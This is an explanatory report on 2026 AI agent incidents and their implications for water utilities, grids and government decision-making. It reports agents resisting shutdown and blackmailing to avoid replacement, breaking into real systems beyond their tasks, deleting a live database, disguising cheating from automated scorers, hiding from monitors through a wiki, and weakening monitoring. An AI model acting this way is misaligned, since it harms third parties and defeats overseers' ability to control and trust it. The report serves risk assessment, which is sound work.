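In one such experiment, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of Palisade Research, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models had misread their goal, because the prompt also asked them to finish the problems. They report in *Self-preservation or Instruction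 Ambiguity?* that the sabotage disappeared once the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority. At least in that set-up, the models seem to have been confused about which instruction took priority rather than trying to survive.

### Experiments on blackmail and out-of-scope attacks

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, which tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, an agent reading a fictional firm's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the agent that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the experimenters removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the agent's goal and the firm's, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. Explicit instructions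 against such behaviour made blackmail rarer but did not eliminate it.

Critics object that the scenario was contrived. It left the agent almost no harmless way to protect its goal and put the affair in plain view, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply continue the story. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario was artificial and knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise this kind of research more broadly. They compare it with 1970s studies of ape language, whose researchers relied on anecdotes and read human abilities into animals' behaviour.

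Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test, which is hard to reconcile with the objection that it was only playing along. But the 96% blackmail rate comes from a scenario built to produce blackmail, so a utility can't use it to estimate how often an agent in its control room would threaten anyone.

The UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs in July 2026 were less contrived in this respect. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve secret information. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. The Institute gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It identified 19 events in which agents went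 outside the exercise, or about 16% of runs if each event came from a different run. Two events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's testing.

The Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a fully simulated environment that included targets outside the agent's permitted scope. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber filters off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach victims through software they install or depend on. Because these figures count completed attacks, they don't show whether Astra was more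 likely to attempt an attack or just better at completing one.

In all of these hacking tests, the agent's assigned task was to break into something. The tests are therefore better evidence about whether an agent stays within the limits of its task than about whether an agent with a harmless task would start attacking anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In July, OpenAI gave a group of agents a cybersecurity evaluation to solve in an isolated environment. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, relayed in AND Magazine's *Part 2*, the 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of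 them joined the attack.

They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said the attack did not affect Hugging Face's customer data or service availability, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

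OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. A misread goal alone does not convincingly explain those actions. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who tests models for deception, told Scientific American that attacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the evaluation. The agents showed clear signs of specification gaming. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed, they disguised their commands to make their cheating look legitimate to an automated scorer, rather than to people. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this sort of cheating as a common problem in training and testing, and warns that persistence, though valuable, can make it worse.

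The agents also sought far more access than they had, as the theory of instrumental subgoals would predict. Yet some of them persuaded others to end their own runs to gather information for the group. An agent that valued its own survival above everything else wouldn't have agreed to that. The episode fits the more modest form of Omohundro's argument, in which survival matters only as a means to the task.

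Transformer points out that the evaluation, unlike the blackmail study, was not designed to find out whether agents would scheme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, told Fortune (2026) soon after the attack that he saw no sign of models pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another.

A related case looks more like an effort to keep access. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, and many of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Fortune (2026), citing independent researchers, reports that OpenAI's agents used the site for about two months as a private message board, where they shared tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a way for the others to continue.

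### The companies Anthropic's models entered

Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins during exercises in which a model had to find secret information on a fictional target's computers. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet.

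- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run it eventually wrote that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to reach more of its systems.
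- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first thought these were closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. Its researchers replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody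 had authorised it.

A misread goal explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, but not what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in favour of continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the runs. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most replays.

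### Incidents that began with ordinary work

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. However, several other incidents began with tasks unrelated to hacking. Forlini reports that OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents by mid-October. One agent was looking for statistics when a government website refused its request. It got past the site's controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

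Another agent, looking for public information, entered an organisation's internal system and changed it. It kept access it should never have had even after the changes were reversed, took 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not tell its evaluators, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

A third agent, which had to update a cryptocurrency trading app, paid for a step with tokens from someone else's wallet. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обошли защиту сайтов и вывели криптовалюту с чужого кошелька* (2026) reports that the tokens were on a test network and had no value. It also includes OpenAI's caveat that training had encouraged the models to be persistent and that some protections were off.

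In the Australian Medicare case, which became public in September, an OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database while conducting research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI agents hacked websites linked to the U.S. Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission during a long period of testing.

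Mint also describes three less destructive cases at Anthropic that a government department should find familiar. A model working on a statistics project got past a paywall and retrieved total voter counts for Georgia, but it didn't see individual voters' records or change anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form submitted the real one when the practice version wasn't available. None of the three required much skill, and whoever received the false tip or the form could easily have thought it was genuine.

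In late April, during everyday commercial use, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026) recounts the incident in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with a credential and set out to fix it. It used a different credential, from an unrelated file, to delete the storage volume that held the database. Brinsa objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word hides the people who gave the software the power to do damage. He has a point, since the agent could not have deleted the database if that credential had been out of its reach. But the company had not asked for a deletion, so the agent's choice of subgoal was also a cause.

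Other users may have had similar losses. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) lists reports from several developers, but it is an automatically generated summary and therefore weak evidence.

### Incidents since October

On 15 October, India's national computer emergency team warned that AI agents doing research and evaluations had gone beyond their tasks and reached live systems in Indian organisations. The agents saw business records, including personal data, and most of the affected firms were in IT and financial services, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. Also in October, OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring during two internal tasks, according to Al Bayan's *«وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في «أوبن إيه آي» يعطلون أنظمة مراقبتهم*, which cites the Financial Times.

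A third October case shows how much the wording of a goal can matter. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, and some posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents went back to the real one. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post that cites BleepingComputer, identifies the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. A manager who tells an agent to do something "at the lowest cost, whatever happens" is giving a milder version of the instruction never to give up.

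In November, some people blamed AI for a series of outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to technical causes instead, such as a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank. These outages should not go on a list of agent incidents unless new evidence appears.

### Prompt injection is a separate problem

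The published explanations of the incidents above concern what the agents did on their own initiative. In a prompt injection, by contrast, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates the two problems by classing prompt injection as a cause in the agent's context and a misunderstood request as a "cognitive" cause.

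If a database is deleted, an investigator may need the agent's activity logs to tell whether an attacker did it or the agent misread its goal. The difference matters because an attacker can choose the most damaging moment and target, which a mistaken agent has no reason to do, and because clearer goals won't stop an attacker.

Self-chosen subgoals can be hard to distinguish from an attacker's instructions when agents write for one another. An agent that follows cheating tips another agent left on a wiki is acting on text from outside its instructions, even though no human attacker wrote it. Mint reports that an unreleased OpenAI model tried to get around its restrictions by writing instructions to itself in its notes.

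### What the rates show about deployed agents

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking. A fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

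Neither rate is a fixed property of the models. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rates differ so much because harm depends on two things:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation}).$$

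The "situation" here is one where the agent can't finish its task within its limits but could by breaking them. Such situations were very rare among the 481 million transcripts, and the 80% applies only once the agent is in one. No laboratory can know how often a utility's agent would get stuck this way, so the utility has to estimate that itself.

A tiny rate per task can still add up. If an agent did one task an hour and the rate of one in 23,500 applied to each, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be

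$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{23{,}500}\right)^{8760} \approx 31\%.$$

This isn't a forecast for any real utility, because Anthropic's incidents came from hacking exercises that ran for 10 to 34 hours with the usual cyber safeguards off, which is very different from making a routine pumping decision. But a vendor who quotes a rate per task should also say how many tasks the agent will do.

The public counts are probably too low, since victims often notice nothing. None of the affected Indian organisations had detected the access themselves, nor had the two companies Anthropic initially reached. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others are examining tens of thousands of security incidents. By May 2026, METR had catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours. *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*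 (Centrum.cz) reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges at least 80 cases at that company alone, and that OpenAI disputes the allegation as presented. These counts overlap and use different definitions, so they can't be added together.

Such lists also don't show how often deployed agents go wrong, because they leave out the tasks that went well. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents and found that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and only 12% gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

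None of the incidents described here involved operational technology, but that is only mildly reassuring because there is little sign that anyone has connected open-ended agents to it yet.

### Four ways the water utility's agent could fail

The water utility's managers can look for each kind of failure in their proposal, which asks the agent to keep the pressure within limits at the lowest electricity cost. The agent might misread the state of the network and restart a pump that a repair crew had stopped by hand. It might game the goal by running the diesel standby pumps, since diesel doesn't appear on the electricity bill. It might have learned the wrong goal in the vendor's simulator. If electricity there was always cheapest at night, the agent may have learned to pump at night rather than when electricity is cheap, and it would keep pumping at night after the supplier changed its prices.

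The access problem could arise whenever operators take manual control. For example, if they do so during storms and this raises the month's bill, an agent that predicts the higher cost has a reason to keep a second login, or to omit readings from its reports that would lead operators to step in.

The managers should pay most attention to a less dramatic case, closest to what happened in 2026, in which the electricity supplier's website blocks the agent's request for tomorrow's prices. The instruction should tell the agent to report the blocked request and stop there, and state that this rule and any shutdown order take priority over cost. The shutdown experiments suggest that such wording helps. But the managers should expect it to fail sometimes, because the UK AI Security Institute's agents left their exercise even though the prompt had told them which networks they could attack.

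## Judging how much harm an agent could do in infrastructure

Companies lost data, money and staff time in the incidents of 2026. The same behaviour could do worse damage in a water system or a power grid, depending on what equipment the agent can reach. People who want tighter restrictions on agents in infrastructure usually rely on four claims: some physical effects are irreversible, failures spread between connected systems, events can move faster than the people in charge can respond, and many operators may depend on the same model. These claims are mostly about infrastructure rather than AI, so they can be tested against engineering knowledge and the record of ordinary software.

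### Physical damage that nobody can undo

Some actions in a water network are easy to reverse and others aren't, even when they involve the same pump. If an agent runs an inefficient pump overnight, the utility wastes some electricity and can switch pumps in the morning. If the agent makes the water in a long main stop suddenly, it can burst the pipe. Moving water has momentum, and an abrupt change in its speed sends a pressure wave along the pipe. Engineers estimate the size of the wave with the Joukowsky equation,

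$$\Delta p = \rho\, a\, \Delta v,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water (about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), $a$ is the speed of the wave (roughly 1,000 metres per second in a metal pipe) and $\Delta v$ is the change in the water's speed. Stopping water that moves at 1 metre per second therefore changes the pressure by about a million pascals, or 10 bar, which is around twice the normal pressure in many city mains. The wave covers a kilometre in a second, so no operator could intervene. Utilities protect their pipes with slow-closing valves and surge tanks instead.

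An agent can send reversible and irreversible commands through the same tool, so a list of its tools doesn't show which of its actions are irreversible. Harm to people, such as illness from contaminated water, is the clearest irreversible effect.

### How failures spread: the 2003 blackout

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is the standard example of a failure that spread, and the software involved contained no AI. The blackout affected about 50 million people, according to the summary of the official report on Researchclopedia. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, relied on an alarm program that used visual and audible signals to alert its operators to events on the network, according to IT World Canada. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the program had a bug, in software built from four million lines of code.

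The alarms stopped shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nothing alerted the operators that they had. When the main server failed, a backup took over the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. Meanwhile, power lines were sagging into trees and shutting off. Just after 4:05 p.m., an important line between the Sammis and Star substations shut off too. The failures then spread faster than anyone could respond, and the cascade was over in about seven minutes. It reached eight states and Canada, and FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

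A simple model shows why some failures stay local. Suppose each failure causes $\lambda$ further failures on average. If $\lambda$ is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

failures in total. That is 2 failures when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, the average has no limit except the size of the network. Spare capacity keeps $\lambda$ low, because neighbouring lines can take over the load of a lost one. An agent told to minimise cost has a reason to use up spare capacity, so it could make a cascade more likely without causing the first failure itself.

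The claim that failures spread is weaker for water. A power grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, whereas a water network can draw on water stored in tanks, and a failed pump in one town doesn't stop the pumps in the next state. But those pumps need electricity, so a grid failure can still disrupt a water utility.

We would be careful about citing the blackout as proof that one software fault can black out a region. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the organisation that oversees grid reliability, attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act, such as not keeping trees away from the lines, rather than to the alarm program. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) also concluded that the blackout was preventable.

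An agent could also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's program did. If an agent that summarises alarms for a control room stops working or omits important ones, the operators may assume that nothing is wrong, so they need some independent sign that it is still running. The fault itself was different in kind from an agent's, because FirstEnergy's program did not choose what to report, and engineers could find the bug and fix it. An agent that compared line readings with the operators' phone calls might also have helped that afternoon, by detecting that the alarms had stopped while the grid was getting worse. That is a real argument for letting an agent advise.

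### Events that outrun people: Knight Capital

Ordinary software also caused Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused an old setting, which on the eighth server activated a function the firm had not used for years. That function no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. It made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

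Knight had staff present throughout. Before the market opened, its system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too.

People can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

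that is, if they can notice the problem, work out what to do and do it before the damage occurs. In Ohio there was nearly two hours to act, but the operators didn't detect the problem. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong and then made the wrong decision. With a pressure wave in a water main, the time to harm is a few seconds and the other three terms hardly matter. So it is true that events can outrun people, but often the event itself is slow and the people are slower because they lack information.

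Knight's failure shows why a utility should automatically limit the total effect of a system's actions. A cap on losses would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. Other features of the case don't apply to a utility. Knight lost money that investors could replace, and the stock market stayed open. Its software repeated one mistake, while an agent that meets an obstacle may try something different each time, which can make its failures harder to predict. But an agent that read the 97 emails might have found the fault before the market opened.

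### One model behind many operators

A backup protects a system only to the extent that it fails for different reasons. Suppose a pumping station has two controllers, each of which fails on a given day with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail on the same day with probability

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Now suppose that 10% of each controller's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a faulty update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability that both fail becomes

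$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + \left(0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

which is about 100 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third controller of the same kind would barely help. FirstEnergy's backup server was a backup of this sort, because it took over the same stalled program.

The same arithmetic applies to separate utilities that use one model. If 20 utilities each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an agent failure on a given day, they will average one failure every 50 days between them, whether or not the failures share a cause. But if 10% of the failures come from a cause that affects every user of the model, all 20 agents will fail together about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. If the failures were independent, that would effectively never happen. A utility in trouble normally borrows crews and equipment from its neighbours,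 but it can't if they have the same emergency.

The 10% is only an illustration. We found no measurement of how often language-model agents at different organisations fail from the same cause, so this is the least tested of the four claims. It is still plausible, because a few companies supply the strongest models and Amazon's tools already appear in both Duke Energy's studies and the Pacific Northwest laboratory's planned trial. Buying from different suppliers may also give less protection than it seems, because their models can share training data and run in the same harness. Utilities have already depended on shared control software for decades, but having one model behind agents in power, water and telecommunications at once would be new.

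### Tests of agents on simulated plants

Researchers have started to test language-model agents on physical control problems, so far in simulation. The agents have done better than a sceptic might expect, but they had only a narrow range of choices.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated grid so short of voltage support that the standard calculation of its power flows had no solution. The models had to find settings that made the calculation solvable again. They were tested on 46 such cases on a network with 89 connection points. As chatbots that had to propose all their changes without feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% of the cases, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 50% and Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8%. As agents that could test each change in the simulator, all three solved every case.

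However, the agents could make only three kinds of adjustment, one small step at a time. One of their tools tried up to 12 permitted steps and ranked them. Each case ran once per configuration, and a solution could count as a success even if some voltages were outside the normal range. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 92.5 seconds per case, which is fast enough for the two hours before the 2003 cascade but far too slow to replace a protective relay.

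*From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), the test closest to our water utility, simulated a real drainage network in eastern China with two pumping stations and seven pumps. An AI agent read official weather warnings and decided whether to start pumping before the rain. Over ten storms, it cut the volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 69.1% to 90.6% compared with the existing rules, which start a pump when the water reaches a set level. A conventional optimiser did better in all ten storms, but it had perfect rainfall forecasts, complete knowledge of the network and unlimited computing time, which no real utility has.

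The comparison with the existing rules favors the agent, because those rules ignore weather warnings. Tian and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple rule that starts the pumps when a warning arrives, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the agent rather than the warning. Replacing words in the agent's instructions with synonyms also changed its performance, which would be unusual for a pump controller. The harness limited the damage by returning to the existing rules whenever the agent's advice failed the harness's checks.

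Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested ways to check an agent's actions before they take effect. They simulated a chemical plant and introduced faults such as a failed pump or a stuck heater. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 scenarios. With three of the four models, it stopped in 5 to 8 scenarios when the agent's actions were checked. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times without a check, 7 times when fixed rules checked the agent's actions, and 15 times when a language model did. A second language model is therefore not necessarily a safeguard, though results from one small model are weak evidence. The simulation also paused while the agent was thinking, whereas a real plant would keep running.

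Other prototypes are similarly restricted. The water-treatment agent in *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) proposes how much to drain a tank and for how long, within fixed limits. In *GridMind* (2025), the language model chooses which calculation to run and conventional software does the arithmetic. These agents all had a defined problem and a short list of possible actions, so the tests don't show what an open-ended agent would do with a live network. *From Detection to Action* (2026) concludes that the abilities of language models "do not yet amount to deployable fault handling in safety-critical process plants".

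### Whether interlocks already prevent the worst

Plants have interlocks, devices that override a command when a measurement passes a limit, so they don't rely on every decision being good. An interlock works the same way whether the bad command came from an agent, a tired operator or an intruder, which rules out many frightening scenarios. *PLCBench* (2026) notes that even if an attacker gets a command accepted, it may have no effect because the control logic can overwrite it. In the simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, the agents could not bypass any of the plant's 11 interlocks.

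But interlocks leave several gaps:

- An interlock needs working equipment. In the same simulation, an interlock could order a vent to open fully while a fault kept the vent mostly shut.
- It covers the dangers that its designers foresaw, usually as a limit on one measurement. A pressure limit won't stop an agent that drains the tanks slowly at normal pressure.
- It often protects equipment by shutting it down. Six of the 11 simulated interlocks stopped the whole plant. In 2003, relays disconnected lines to protect them, and those disconnections helped the blackout spread.
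- Somebody can tamper with it. *PLCBench* cites Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton as attacks that showed how compromised control or protection functions can affect physical operations.

We think a utility should count an interlock as protection only if the agent cannot reach the interlock's settings, the interlock has its own sensor, and staff have tested the valve or switch it operates. An interlock that meets these conditions may limit the possible harm to an hour without service rather than a ruined pump.

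A local outage is harmful, but a catastrophe requires more to go wrong. In a local outage, crews find the fault, repair it and restore service while the rest of the system keeps running. For a catastrophe, the damage must spread beyond the area that could send help, destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or injure many people before anyone notices. Recovery must also fail. A reviewer can write down each step that would lead to a catastrophe and ask what would stop it.

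For the water utility, the path might start with the agent letting the tanks run low while electricity is expensive. A storm then cuts the power, and the pumps stop. With little water in the tanks, the pressure falls, firefighters can't get enough water, and dirty groundwater seeps into the pipes through leaks. A minimum tank level would prevent the first step, and standby generators would keep the pumps running when the power fails. If both are in place and the agent can't override them, the managers should worry much less about it. Anyone who claims that an agent "could cause a catastrophe" should be able to describe a path like this. Not knowing of one is only partly reassuring, though, because people failed to foresee some past disasters.

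Preventing a catastrophe sometimes requires causing a local outage on purpose, as FirstEnergy could have done around Cleveland. An agent whose goal is to minimise outages has a reason not to cause one.

### Sorting functions by the harm they could do

A utility has to sort its functions by how much harm an agent could do in each before it can choose a restriction. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, is the most detailed published tool we found for this. It is written for electric utilities and puts uses of AI into four levels according to what would happen if the system failed. Predictive maintenance is at the lowest level, demand forecasting at the second, fault location at the third, and autonomous real-time control of the grid at the highest. The level depends heavily on whether people have time to review an output before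 anyone acts on it. Predictive maintenance is rated low partly because engineers review the plan before they schedule the work, so a utility that removed the review could no longer rely on the rating.

The workbook also has a scoring sheet with nine categories, including safety, length of outage, damage to equipment and cost. Each gets a score from 0 to 5. A total of up to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and anything above is high. We think adding the scores is a mistake. Suppose an error in chemical dosing poisoned people but left the pipes and the data intact. It might score 5 for safety, 5 for reputation, 3 each for cost, loss of service and duration, and 0 for the rest, which adds up to 19, a medium risk. It would be safer to let the worst single score set the level.

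The electricity industry is developing its own scheme. SAFERai.power, an initiative led by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), will produce a risk framework with use-case tiers, evidence templates and an open-source assessment tool. T&D World reports that more than 25 organisations have joined as founding members. According to EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page, the framework will cover four degrees of autonomy (advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use) and require stronger safeguards as the possible consequences and the system's power to make changes increase. The page does not list the tiers. Version 1.0 is due 13 to 18 months into the project and the full toolkit in 2028, so utilities assessing proposals now have to classify them themselves.

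Four questions are enough for a first estimate of how much harm an agent could do. How severe is the worst credible harm? Can anyone reverse it? Will people notice and respond before it happens? How many people would it affect? The reviewer should answer these for the worst thing the agent could do with its access, not for its assigned job. The table applies them to four tasks at the hypothetical water utility, before counting any interlocks.

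| Task | Worst credible harm | Reversible? | Time before harm | People affected | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | A wrong figure misleads a manager | Yes, with a correction | Days or weeks | Few, unless somebody acts on it | Low |
| Scheduling maintenance | A backup pump is in pieces when the main one fails | Mostly | Days to months | About 12,500, the average for one station | Moderate |
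| Setting pumps | A main bursts, or the tanks are empty during a fire | Pressure yes, fire damage no | Seconds for a burst, hours for the tanks | One district or several | High |
| Changing chemical dosing | Unsafe water makes people ill | No | Hours | Up to 500,000 | Highest |

Dosing ranks above pumping because dosing problems take longer to detect, even though a pressure wave travels much faster than water flows to a tap. A burst main is obvious, but a standard laboratory test for bacteria takes about a day, and by then customers may have drunk the water.

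The utility's proposal covers only the pumps, so the managers can exclude dosing. They should check that the agent cannot reach the dosing controllers over the same network, because if it can, it belongs at the highest level regardless of its instructions. If the agent only drafted the next day's schedule (autonomy level 2), operators would have hours rather than seconds to spot a mistake, and the utility would probably keep most of the electricity savings.

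## Judging the use of agents in government

Before using an agent to make a decision, a government department has to ask whether it may hand over that decision at all, as well as how much harm the agent could do. A pump can be judged by whether the pressure is right, but a refusal of benefits can be wrong even when the person didn't qualify, if the official had no authority to refuse or never let the person answer the evidence. The state can also take people's money or deport them, and they can't switch to a competitor.

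### Who may exercise an official power

Legislatures give powers to particular offices. A social security act might give the head of a department the power to decide claims, and allow that person to delegate it to staff of a certain rank. If anyone else decides a claim, a court can set the decision aside, however sensible it was. An agent holds no office, so it has no authority to decide claims unless a law grants it.

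An Australian tax officer used a template to produce a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt with a lump sum. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), most of the judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive the remaining interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. Similarly, if an agent approved benefit claims without legal authority, the claimants might find that their approval letters were not legally binding.

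A parliament can fix much of this by changing the law. Australia's social security legislation already lets the department use computer programs to make decisions, as long as the department's head controls the programs. It is debatable whether an agent that chooses its own methods is under such control. German law allows a fully automated administrative decision only where a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement, which excludes most of the work that would need an open-ended agent.

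Having an official sign the agent's decisions may not be enough either. An official who signs 200 decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each, and a court could reasonably doubt that she made any of them herself.

### Reasons, and a way to contest the decision

The state owes people reasons for its decisions so that they can spot mistakes and appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that administrators can trace an odd result from a traditional database step by step, but may not be able to reproduce an AI system's reasons for suggesting that someone should lose a benefit.

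A language model can write fluent reasons for any decision, but those reasons may not be the ones that led to it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when A was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

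Two scandals show how much damage automated decisions can do when people have no practical way to contest them. Neither involved an AI agent.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed back welfare payments that it said people should not have received. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the program took the year's income from tax records and divided it by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The program would assume that she had earned

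$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = \text{A\$}1{,}000$$

in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and could demand money back that she had been entitled to. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

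In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, often the full amount over a small mistake. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The authority picked out risky applications with a self-learning model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed these applications were not told why the model had picked each one. The model was only one cause, since officials and courts also applied a very harsh repayment rule.

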